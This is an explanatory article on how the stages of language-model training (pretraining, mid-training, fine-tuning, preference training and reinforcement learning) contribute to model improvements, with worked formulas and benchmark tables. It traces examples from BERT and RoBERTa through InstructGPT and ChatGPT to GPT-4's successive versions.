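# Fine-tuning and incremental improvements behind major AI model advances

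## How a language model is built, refined and compared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers build these models in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and papers. A good part of the improvement seen by users and measured on benchmarks since 2018 came from later work on already pretrained models and from a long series of small changes to training methods, though commentators tend to credit a bigger pretraining run when a new generation of models appears. The size of that part is disputed, and it depends on the year and on what people count as the same model.

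### From random numbers to a base model

A network starts with billions of parameters, adjustable numbers set to random values. During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. A procedure called an optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the fullest public record of the whole sequence. It documents every stage of a model family, including the intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the version with 32 billion parameters used 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then another 35 days on 1,024. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of code and mathematics, but only continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply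 with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

The next stage, mid-training, continues next-token prediction on a smaller and better selection of data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by whether they change the data, the learning rate (the size of each parameter update, which developers lower at this point) or the context length (how much text the model can take in at once). The term is new and has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies its own working definition. The amount of training also varies widely. By Mo and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-V3 had 120 billion tokens of long-context training after 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining,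 while Qwen3 had a second stage of 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, roughly as many as OLMo 2, Ai2's previous family, had in its entire first stage.

Olmo 3's mid-training took only about a day and a half. Ai2 ran it twice in parallel with different random seeds, using 100 billion tokens each time, and averaged the two sets of parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on a group of math benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and on code from 29.8 to 39.7. Averaging the parameters contributed to the math gain, since the two separate runs scored only 66.8 and 65.4. Part of the improvement probably reflects practice, because Ai2 had deliberately included math problems, instructions and worked reasoning in the mix. Ai2 then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, which extended its context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens but lowered its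 math score by eight points.

### Post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a model that continues text into an assistant by training it further on example conversations. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens in the assistant's replies count toward it, as in the rerun of OLMo 2's later stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out long reasoning before it answers, Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples. Much of the reasoning in them came from two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. It can be used at almost any stage, and it lets a developer benefit from a large training run that somebody else paid for.

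Preference training gives a model a prompt and two responses, and teaches it to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does this without a separate model to score the responses. Developers had mostly used this stage to match human tastes, but Ettinger and colleagues chose pairs with a clear gap in capability. They found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after this stage than directly after SFT.

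In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own scored attempts instead of imitating examples. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, the scorer is a program that checks a final answer or runs the code. In the OLMo 2 rerun, the reward was ten times the checker's score, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

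Olmo 3 Think 32B scored as follows after each of these steps. The last column shows results from the same RL run after it had continued for much longer.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL (Olmo 3) | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions, mostly knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
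| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Instruction-following scores nearly doubled, while knowledge scores barely changed. Chat quality scores rose with DPO, then fell back to exactly where they had started. The same weeks of work can therefore look like a large improvement or none at all, depending on which benchmark someone quotes.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the whole sequence into one nested expression:

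$$M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]]$$

$M_{\text{rand}}$ is the network with random parameters, and each layer around it is a round of training that starts from the model the layer inside it produced. A developer can therefore redo an outer layer as often as the budget allows and keep everything inside it. For example, they can run new mid-training on an old pretrained model, new fine-tuning on an old mid-trained model, or more RL after all the earlier stages. If they change pretraining, they have to redo all the later stages.

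Two more kinds of improvement leave the model's parameters unchanged. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in, so it can, for example, edit a file, run the tests and try again. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, such as for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. On its *OpenAI* page, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives the same release of GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index at the "high" reasoning setting and 62 at the two settings above it.

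In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. This is a useful first approximation but slightly too simple, because models also gain some knowledge after pretraining. Mid-training alone added five points to Olmo 3's MMLU score.

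### Base models and releases

A release is whatever a developer ships under a name. Several releases can share one base model, and a new version number does not necessarily mean a new base. Ai2 built Think, Instruct and "RL Zero" variants on the Olmo 3 bases, training each differently. Three weeks after the launch, it released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. According to an update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the team made this model by resuming the old RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The model card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists the same base, Olmo-3-32B, for the 3 and 3.1 models.

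OpenAI's version numbers are harder to interpret. The company's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a "unified system" that sometimes responds quickly and sometimes thinks longer. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives one number to three models of different cost, Sol, Terra and Luna. If the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is right, GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base and GPT-5 did not, though there may have been partial retraining between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

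The term "base" is also used inconsistently. Ai2's "Olmo 3 Base" is the model after mid-training and context extension. Some people call a model a new base whenever fresh mid-training gives it more recent knowledge, even if the underlying pretraining run is the same. Readers therefore need a statement from the developer or a measurement, not just a version number, to know whether a release rests on new pretraining.

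### Refinement and recipe change

"Incremental improvement" can mean either refinement or a recipe change. Refinement gets better results from the same pretrained base through mid-training, post-training, a better harness or more inference compute. A recipe change alters the data, architecture, optimizer or settings, and takes effect only when someone trains a model with it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives rotary embeddings (a way of encoding each token's position) and training-data filtering as examples of innovations that make training more efficient.

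Small changes to a training recipe can add up to a large improvement. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both come in a 32-billion-parameter size with largely the same architecture, though Olmo 3 has a longer context window, and in three of every four layers each token attends only to a stretch of nearby text. After pretraining and before any refinement, OLMo 2 scored 33.2 on the math group and Olmo 3 scored 48.4, despite training on a trillion fewer tokens. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the math gain mostly to their data, which they had weighted towards science and mathematics. Olmo 3's MMLU score was slightly lower, at 71.7 compared with 72.3 for OLMo 2.

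Someone with a copy of OLMo 2 could not add that improvement to it. Better data is harder to classify, because a developer can use it in a new pretraining run or to mid-train an old model. Some architecture changes are also hard to classify, and *OctoThinker* counts those that make a model more efficient to run as part of mid-training. A recipe change sometimes improves a model only after a later stage. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay* reports that leaving it high produces better models after SFT.

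The two routes differ greatly in the compute they need. Calculated from Ai2's figures, the 21 extra days of RL took about 4,700 GPU-days, and the pretraining run took about 40,700. A developer who can get a visible gain with less than an eighth of the compute, without waiting for a new base model, has an obvious reason to release refinements between pretraining runs.

### Log-perplexity and compute

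Benchmark scores of finished models mix all the stages together. To compare base models alone, developers measure how well each one predicts text that they kept out of its training data. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a held-out passage runs on with the four tokens "the old kitchen floor", and a model gives them these (made-up) probabilities:

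| True next token | Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| old | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kitchen | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| floor | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The right-hand column adds up to about 4.61, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.15. Perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2, as if the model were choosing evenly among about three tokens at each step. Lower values are better, and a model that gave "old" a probability of 0.20 would bring the log-perplexity down to 0.98.

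Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, and it is what pretraining minimizes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 post in which OpenAI published the figure for its own base models, acknowledges three drawbacks. Developers test on different data. Nobody knows the floor, which is set by the part of the text that no model could predict. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but does not lower its log-perplexity at all. This last drawback helps in separating pretraining from refinement, but it makes the measure a poor summary of overall progress.

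Models also split text into tokens differently, so per-token averages are not directly comparable across model families. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raises this problem and passes on a suggestion from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman to report bits per byte. This measure divides the negative log-probability of a text by its number of bytes, which is the same for every model. Ai2 already used it to guide the development of Olmo 3.

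The other yardstick is the input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens it comes to roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

because each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the network and about four more to work out the update. Olmo 3 32B comes to $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12})$, or about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Each of its mid-training runs took about 2% of that.

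Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard formula that ties loss to size and data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the unknown floor, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. More parameters and more data shrink the second and third terms. Better methods also shrink them, and Ho and colleagues model this as if the network and the dataset had both grown. This leads to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data. If a new data filter lets a run reach the old loss with half the compute, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with the filter counts as $2 \times 10^{24}$. A related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the extra training compute that would have given the same benefit as a refinement.

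Ho and colleagues deliberately exclude refinements such as better fine-tuning, so their estimate covers only changes to the pretraining recipe. Epoch AI adds that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. Distillation further distorts estimates of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, but only if the compute used to train BERT is left out.

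A base model's benchmark scores are an unreliable measure of its value. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models with more compute often score below smaller ones, whereas the best scores that models reach after post-training rise steadily with compute. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how developers tested how far post-training could improve their unfinished base model and adjusted the pretraining recipe accordingly. If a base model's value shows only after post-training, it will be difficult to divide the credit between pretraining and post-training.

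### Dividing the credit

In a hypothetical example, a developer has an old and a new base model, and an old and a new post-training recipe, and tests all four combinations on one benchmark.

| Invented scores | Old post-training recipe | New post-training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old base** | 20 | 50 |
| **New base** | 30 | 80 |

The company's previous release scored 20 and its new one scores 80, a gain of 60 points. If the refinement is counted first, it raises the old base from 20 to 50, which is 30 points, or 50% of the gain. If the new base is counted first, it raises the score from 20 to 30, and the refinement adds the remaining 50 points, or 83% of the gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new recipe works better on the new base, and the 20 extra points that appear only when the two are combined don't naturally belong to either change.

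A common solution is to average over the possible orders, which gives the refinement 40 points, or 67%. This average is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to divide credit for the progress in image recognition from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, assigning 70.6% to better algorithms and 29.3% to more compute. The average is a fair convention, but it does not reveal a true share.

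Complete grids do exist for small models. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) applies the same post-training on code to six base models, including two generations of Alibaba's Qwen at the same size. Post-training raised Qwen1.5-7B from 36.2 to 36.9 on a group of question-answering tests, and Qwen2.5-7B from 43.3 to 46.2. Of the ten points between the lowest and highest of those four scores, post-training accounts for 7% if it is counted before the change of base model and 29% if it is counted after, which averages to 18%. That share can't be applied to commercial models, which get far heavier post-training. It also depends on the test. All 60 of the study's narrower training runs improved question answering, but only 24 improved the combined score for code and mathematics.

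For larger models, public data rarely fill all four cells. When the refinement is mid-training, even Ai2's stage-by-stage table has no score for the Olmo 3 base with the OLMo 2 mix, or for the OLMo 2 base with the Olmo 3 mix. After mid-training, OLMo 2 32B scored 53.9 on the math group and Olmo 3 32B scored 69.7. Mid-training added about 21 points in each case, but these similar gains don't establish that the new pretraining accounts for the whole difference. The new mix may still be better than the old one, which might have added only ten points to a base that had already learned so much mathematics.

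The reason is mostly money. *Puro-2B* (2026) examines whether the choice of pretraining recipe still matters after SFT. It reports that a released checkpoint is usually not enough to answer the question, rerunning the training is expensive, and cheap small-scale versions may be too weak to give stable results. It therefore introduces a model cheap enough to pretrain with more than one recipe. Companies with closed models generally publish the top left cell one year and the bottom right cell the next. An outsider who has only the 20 and the 80 cannot rule out any split of the 60-point difference.

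## 2018 to 2022: small amounts of later training begin to rival larger models

In 2018, fine-tuning a language model meant training it for a single task. Google's BERT, released that year, learned from unlabeled text by predicting hidden words. Developers then trained a separate copy of BERT for each task, using labeled examples of that task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To get higher scores, researchers mostly designed new pretrained models. By the end of 2022, a single round of fine-tuning could improve a model on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, using less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

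### Retraining two old designs

Some of the progress that researchers credited to new designs in those years could also be achieved by training old ones differently. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and its objective of predicting hidden words, but changed the rest of the training. They hid a new selection of words each time a passage appeared and dropped a second task, in which BERT predicted whether two passages belonged together. They also updated the parameters on about 8,000 sequences at a time instead of 256, used ten times as much text and trained for much longer. The table adds these changes cumulatively and includes XLNet, a rival design from 2019 that learned to predict tokens in shuffled order.

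| Model | Sequences seen (BERT = 1) | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 1 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, similar text to BERT | 3 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, ten times the text | 3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 9 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, longer still | 16 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet-large, similar text to BERT | 1 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| XLNet-large, more text | 4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |

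SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a paragraph, or recognize that the paragraph has none. MNLI tests the sentence-pair judgment mentioned above. The final RoBERTa scored slightly higher than XLNet on both. It also averaged 88.5 on the leaderboard of GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, compared with XLNet's 88.4.

About 70% of RoBERTa's gain over BERT came in the first step, before any new text was added. But that step used three times as many sequences as BERT's training, and BERT had spent 90% of its updates on shortened sequences, so that gain reflects both a better recipe and more compute. Liu and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison on the smaller BERT-base, using the original number of sequences. On SQuAD 2.0, the published BERT-base scored 76.3, their retrained version 79.1, and XLNet at least 81.0. On MNLI, the three scored 84.3, 84.7 and at least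 85.6. Retuning therefore recovered more than half of XLNet's lead on SQuAD 2.0 and less than a third on MNLI. XLNet's design helped, but less than the published scores had suggested, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that XLNet might also have improved with more tuning.

Image recognition had a similar history. The standard network was the 2015 ResNet, and newer designs regularly beat it. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added eight training changes to a 200-layer ResNet, then two small architectural ones. After each change, they measured how often the network's top prediction was correct on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

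| Change, added in this order | Accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-200 | 79.0 | |
| Lower the learning rate along a smooth curve | 79.3 | +0.3 |
| Train for 350 passes over the data, up from 90 | 78.8 | −0.5 |
| Average the parameters over many updates | 79.1 | +0.3 |
| Make the target labels slightly less than certain | 80.4 | +1.3 |
| Skip random layers during training | 80.6 | +0.2 |
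| Distort the training images at random | 81.0 | +0.4 |
| Switch off random units near the output (dropout) | 80.7 | −0.3 |
| Weaken the pull of parameters towards zero (weight decay) | 82.2 | +1.5 |
| Architecture: reweight the network's channels | 82.9 | +0.7 |
| Architecture: adjust how layers shrink the image | 83.4 | +0.5 |

The training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or nearly three quarters. The figures in the individual rows are less reliable, because the changes interact. Extra passes over the data lowered accuracy at first, since the network began to overfit, and helped only when combined with the later methods. Weakening the weight decay raised accuracy by 1.5 points here but lowered it by 0.8 points on a ResNet-200 that used none of the other methods.

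Bello and colleagues also changed how they scaled the network up. The resulting family of ResNets roughly matched the accuracy of EfficientNet, a well-known 2019 design, while running 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the architecture unchanged and reached 80.4% accuracy with a 50-layer ResNet, compared with the 76.5% that Bello and colleagues quote for the original.

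It is less clear how far such gains carry over to other problems. The training changes accounted for 4.0 of the 4.8 points gained on a video test, but Bello and colleagues warn that training methods may generalize less well than architectures. Randomly distorting images, for example, helps most when the dataset is small.

### A different objective for PaLM

RoBERTa and the retuned ResNets all needed new training runs because they changed the training recipe. That was affordable for a model like RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, but much less attractive for PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, which had 540 billion parameters and had been trained on next-token prediction with 780 billion tokens.

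In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) briefly trained the existing PaLM further on a mixture of different tasks. In half of the extra training, the model received the first part of a passage and predicted the rest. Each token in that first part could draw on the tokens in it that came later as well as earlier. In the other half, the model filled gaps in the text, much as BERT had done. Some gaps were short, about three tokens each, and others were long or covered up to half the text. The passages came from the same data as PaLM's pretraining, so the resulting model, U-PaLM, had no new source of facts.

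The extra training used 1.3 billion tokens and took about five days on 512 chips. Tay and colleagues put this at 0.16% of PaLM's pretraining, though the FLOP totals in their results give the 0.1% in the paper's title. U-PaLM beat PaLM on 21 of 26 standard language tasks. Scores rose from 69.3 to 70.7 on the exam questions of MMLU, from 54.9 to 58.5 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 44.8 to 49.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models had done poorly.

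The gains were uneven in a way that fits the method. On two spatial puzzles, one of which involves working out whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start, even an 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM outperformed the full-size PaLM. Tay and colleagues suggest that reading the whole question in both directions helped. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the large model's score with no examples in the prompt fell from 76.9 to 76.4.

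U-PaLM also provided an early estimate of how much compute later training could save. Tay and colleagues applied their method to a PaLM checkpoint from partway through pretraining, and the result matched the finished PaLM's average score on the 26 tasks. The finished PaLM had used about 2.35 times as much compute, a difference of 4.4 million chip-hours. This saving was measured at only one point in one run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage was largest in the middle of training and shrank as PaLM's own progress levelled off. The large PaLM had stopped training well before its progress levelled off, which left more room for improvement.

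### Instruction tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one task sometimes helped it with another. Liu and colleagues got better results on three of the smaller GLUE tasks by starting from a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on MNLI. Instruction tuning extended this idea to many tasks at once. Developers rewrote existing datasets as plain-language requests, such as asking the model to translate a sentence or say whether a review was positive. They then fine-tuned one model on all of these requests together and tested it on tasks they had left out of the training. FLAN, an early version from Google in 2021, used 62 tasks and a model with 137 billion parameters.

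In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google fine-tuned PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks to make Flan-PaLM. Some training examples included worked answers to similar questions, and some showed step-by-step reasoning. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that the fine-tuning used 0.2% of PaLM's pretraining compute. Performance on tasks held out of the fine-tuning improved with both the number of fine-tuning tasks and the size of the model.

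Applying the same instruction tuning to U-PaLM produced Flan-U-PaLM, a better model than either method produced alone. It outperformed the original PaLM by 10% across four groups of difficult tests, using less than 0.4% more training compute. Wei and Tay give no separate figure for instruction tuning. They also report a score of 75.4% on MMLU, about six points above PaLM, but part of that gain came from inference compute, because the model reasoned through each question several times and its most common answer was scored.

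### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI's customers could use GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, but they had to word their requests so that a useful answer was a likely continuation of the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on requests like those its customers sent, producing InstructGPT.

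The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, most of them in English, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations started to get worse after one pass through the data, but the team made 16 passes because people preferred the answers of the models that had trained for longer.

For the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than writing, and one ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that gives any response a single score, $r$. Training fits the scores to this formula:

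$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If response A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. With a two-point difference, it predicts 88%.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a pool of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the parameters. A model trained this way can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty:

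$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of the answer $y$ under the model in training with its probability under the model from step one. An answer that has become much more likely than before loses some of its reward, and $\beta$, which OpenAI set to 0.02, controls how much.

For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), and reinforcement learning took 60. These were 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The figures exclude the contractors' work, but Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

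In the evaluation, raters preferred the large InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The small model's training did rely on a larger model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that scored its answers.

### What a preference measures

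A preference rating records which response to a request one person prefers. In the final evaluation, OpenAI asked its raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. Raters who had produced none of the training data favored InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of its trainers. Still, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater.

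The choice of requests also matters. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of OpenAI's prompts, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, made up about 18%. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over those from a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues tuned on the FLAN tasks. Flan-PaLM's gains on exams therefore don't imply gains with raters like InstructGPT's, or vice versa.

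People's preference for a model's answers does not measure how much the model knows or can do. Tuning made up for a hundredfold difference in size when people judged answers to everyday requests, but not on academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues ran eight such tests with worked examples in the prompt, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored below the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all of them. It scored 58.3 to GPT-3's 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0, and 27.7 to 39.9 on translation from French.

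A good prompt gave GPT-3 some of the same advantage without any training. Two of the paper's authors each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best one, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85% without it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that so little extra training could not teach it much. Researchers debated at greater length in 2023 whether tuning adds ability or only style.

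InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3 in some respects. In tasks that required using only the supplied information, such as summarizing a text, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But an answer can please a rater and still be wrong or evasive. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories that it attributed to experts. They also found that it hedged too much on simple questions, and they suspect this was because their instructions had encouraged raters to reward humility.

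### Losses on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at several other tasks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. To counter this, they also trained the model to predict the next token in text from GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning, using eight pretraining examples for every answer it generated. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

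| Test | GPT-3 | RL only | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (arithmetic on a passage), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

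OpenAI said that mixing in pretraining text had removed most of the damage. That is fair for prompts with examples, where the SQuAD 2.0 score recovered completely and the HellaSwag score ended above its starting point. Without examples, however, the DROP score regained only about two of the fourteen points it had lost. Raters' preferences hardly changed when OpenAI added the pretraining text, so preference ratings alone would not have shown the losses or the recovery. Strengthening the penalty for drifting was not a substitute, since even 100 times the usual penalty failed to restore the scores in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

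### ChatGPT

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's paid interface for developers in January 2022. In the last week of November, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another model for developers, as part of what it now called the GPT-3.5 series. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had learned from human demonstrations and from model answers that scored well. The new version added reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to a blog post by the data company Scale quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022).

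OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT to fine-tune a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. The main difference was in the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to train the reward model, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

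ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to language models, was a refinement of a GPT-3.5 model that was already many months old. Refinement explains only part of the improvement over GPT-3, because the GPT-3.5 model was itself newer. OpenAI's announcement gave no scores for either ChatGPT or the GPT-3.5 model, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from refinement. OpenAI did acknowledge that training on preferences had contributed to ChatGPT often being too wordy, partly because the trainers had favored longer answers that looked more thorough.

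## 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4 is updated under the same name

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. For roughly a year, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI released several revised versions of GPT-4 during that year, and outsiders could not always tell whether the base model had changed as well.

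### The versions

GPT-4's base model was seven months old at launch. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led its post-training team, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that it had finished training in August 2022. The first fine-tuned versions reused the methods behind OpenAI's instruction-following models. Schulman recalled that they were occasionally amazing but hallucinated a lot and sometimes produced unhinged text. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent six months fine-tuning the model before launch. OpenAI kept revising the model during that time, and the exam scores in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) come from three snapshots, dated December 16, February 23 and March 1.

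The launch version was a clear improvement on GPT-3.5. In a blind comparison on 5,214 user prompts, raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. Both the base model and the fine-tuning were new, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the larger model and its larger pretraining dataset seemed to account for part of the gain in accuracy. Outsiders had little way to check this, because the technical report omits the model's size, its training compute, the make-up of its data and the details of its training.

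OpenAI labeled its GPT-4 snapshots by month and day. The launch model was gpt-4-0314, and gpt-4-0613 followed in June. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, compared both with the GPT-4 base model as successive stages of tuning. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, because it inferred from outside OpenAI that this model probably had a different base. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000, but that doesn't prove the base was new, since mid-training can extend an existing base's context. OpenAI followed GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o in May 2024.

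Comparing GPT-4 in March and June 2023 is therefore the best available way to isolate the effect of refinement, because comparisons that extend into 2024 may also reflect new pretraining.

### What OpenAI's leaders credited

Six days after the launch, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the leap to GPT-4 came from technical advances or from alignment work. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman pointed to many technical leaps in the base model. He said OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together", and that it looked to outsiders as if the company had done one thing to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when it had done hundreds. His examples were how OpenAI collected and cleaned its data, ran the training, and designed the optimizer and the architecture.

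Nearly all of those are recipe changes. The remark supports the idea that many small improvements add up, but it isn't evidence for refining an old base.

Altman returned to the theme a year later when Fridman, in *Transcript for Sam Altman*, asked about the main obstacles to GPT-5. Paraphrasing his colleague Ilya Sutskever, Altman said, "We multiply 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing." If 200 changes each made training 1% more efficient without interfering with each other, the combined gain would be $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3 times. At 2% each, it would be more than 50 times. Real changes do interfere, as the retuned ResNets had shown, and Altman didn't say how large any of the 200 were.

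In the same interview he described post-training as a "little wrapper" on the base model in terms of compute, but said it was really important and took a huge amount of work. He also thought the public changed its mind about AI after ChatGPT more because of the interface and the tuning than because of the underlying model.

Schulman made the strongest claim for refinement in May 2024. Patel said that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's, and asked whether post-training explained the whole difference. Schulman replied that "most of that is post-training". The factors he listed were better data, more data, more rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use, and changes in what OpenAI asked its annotators to do.

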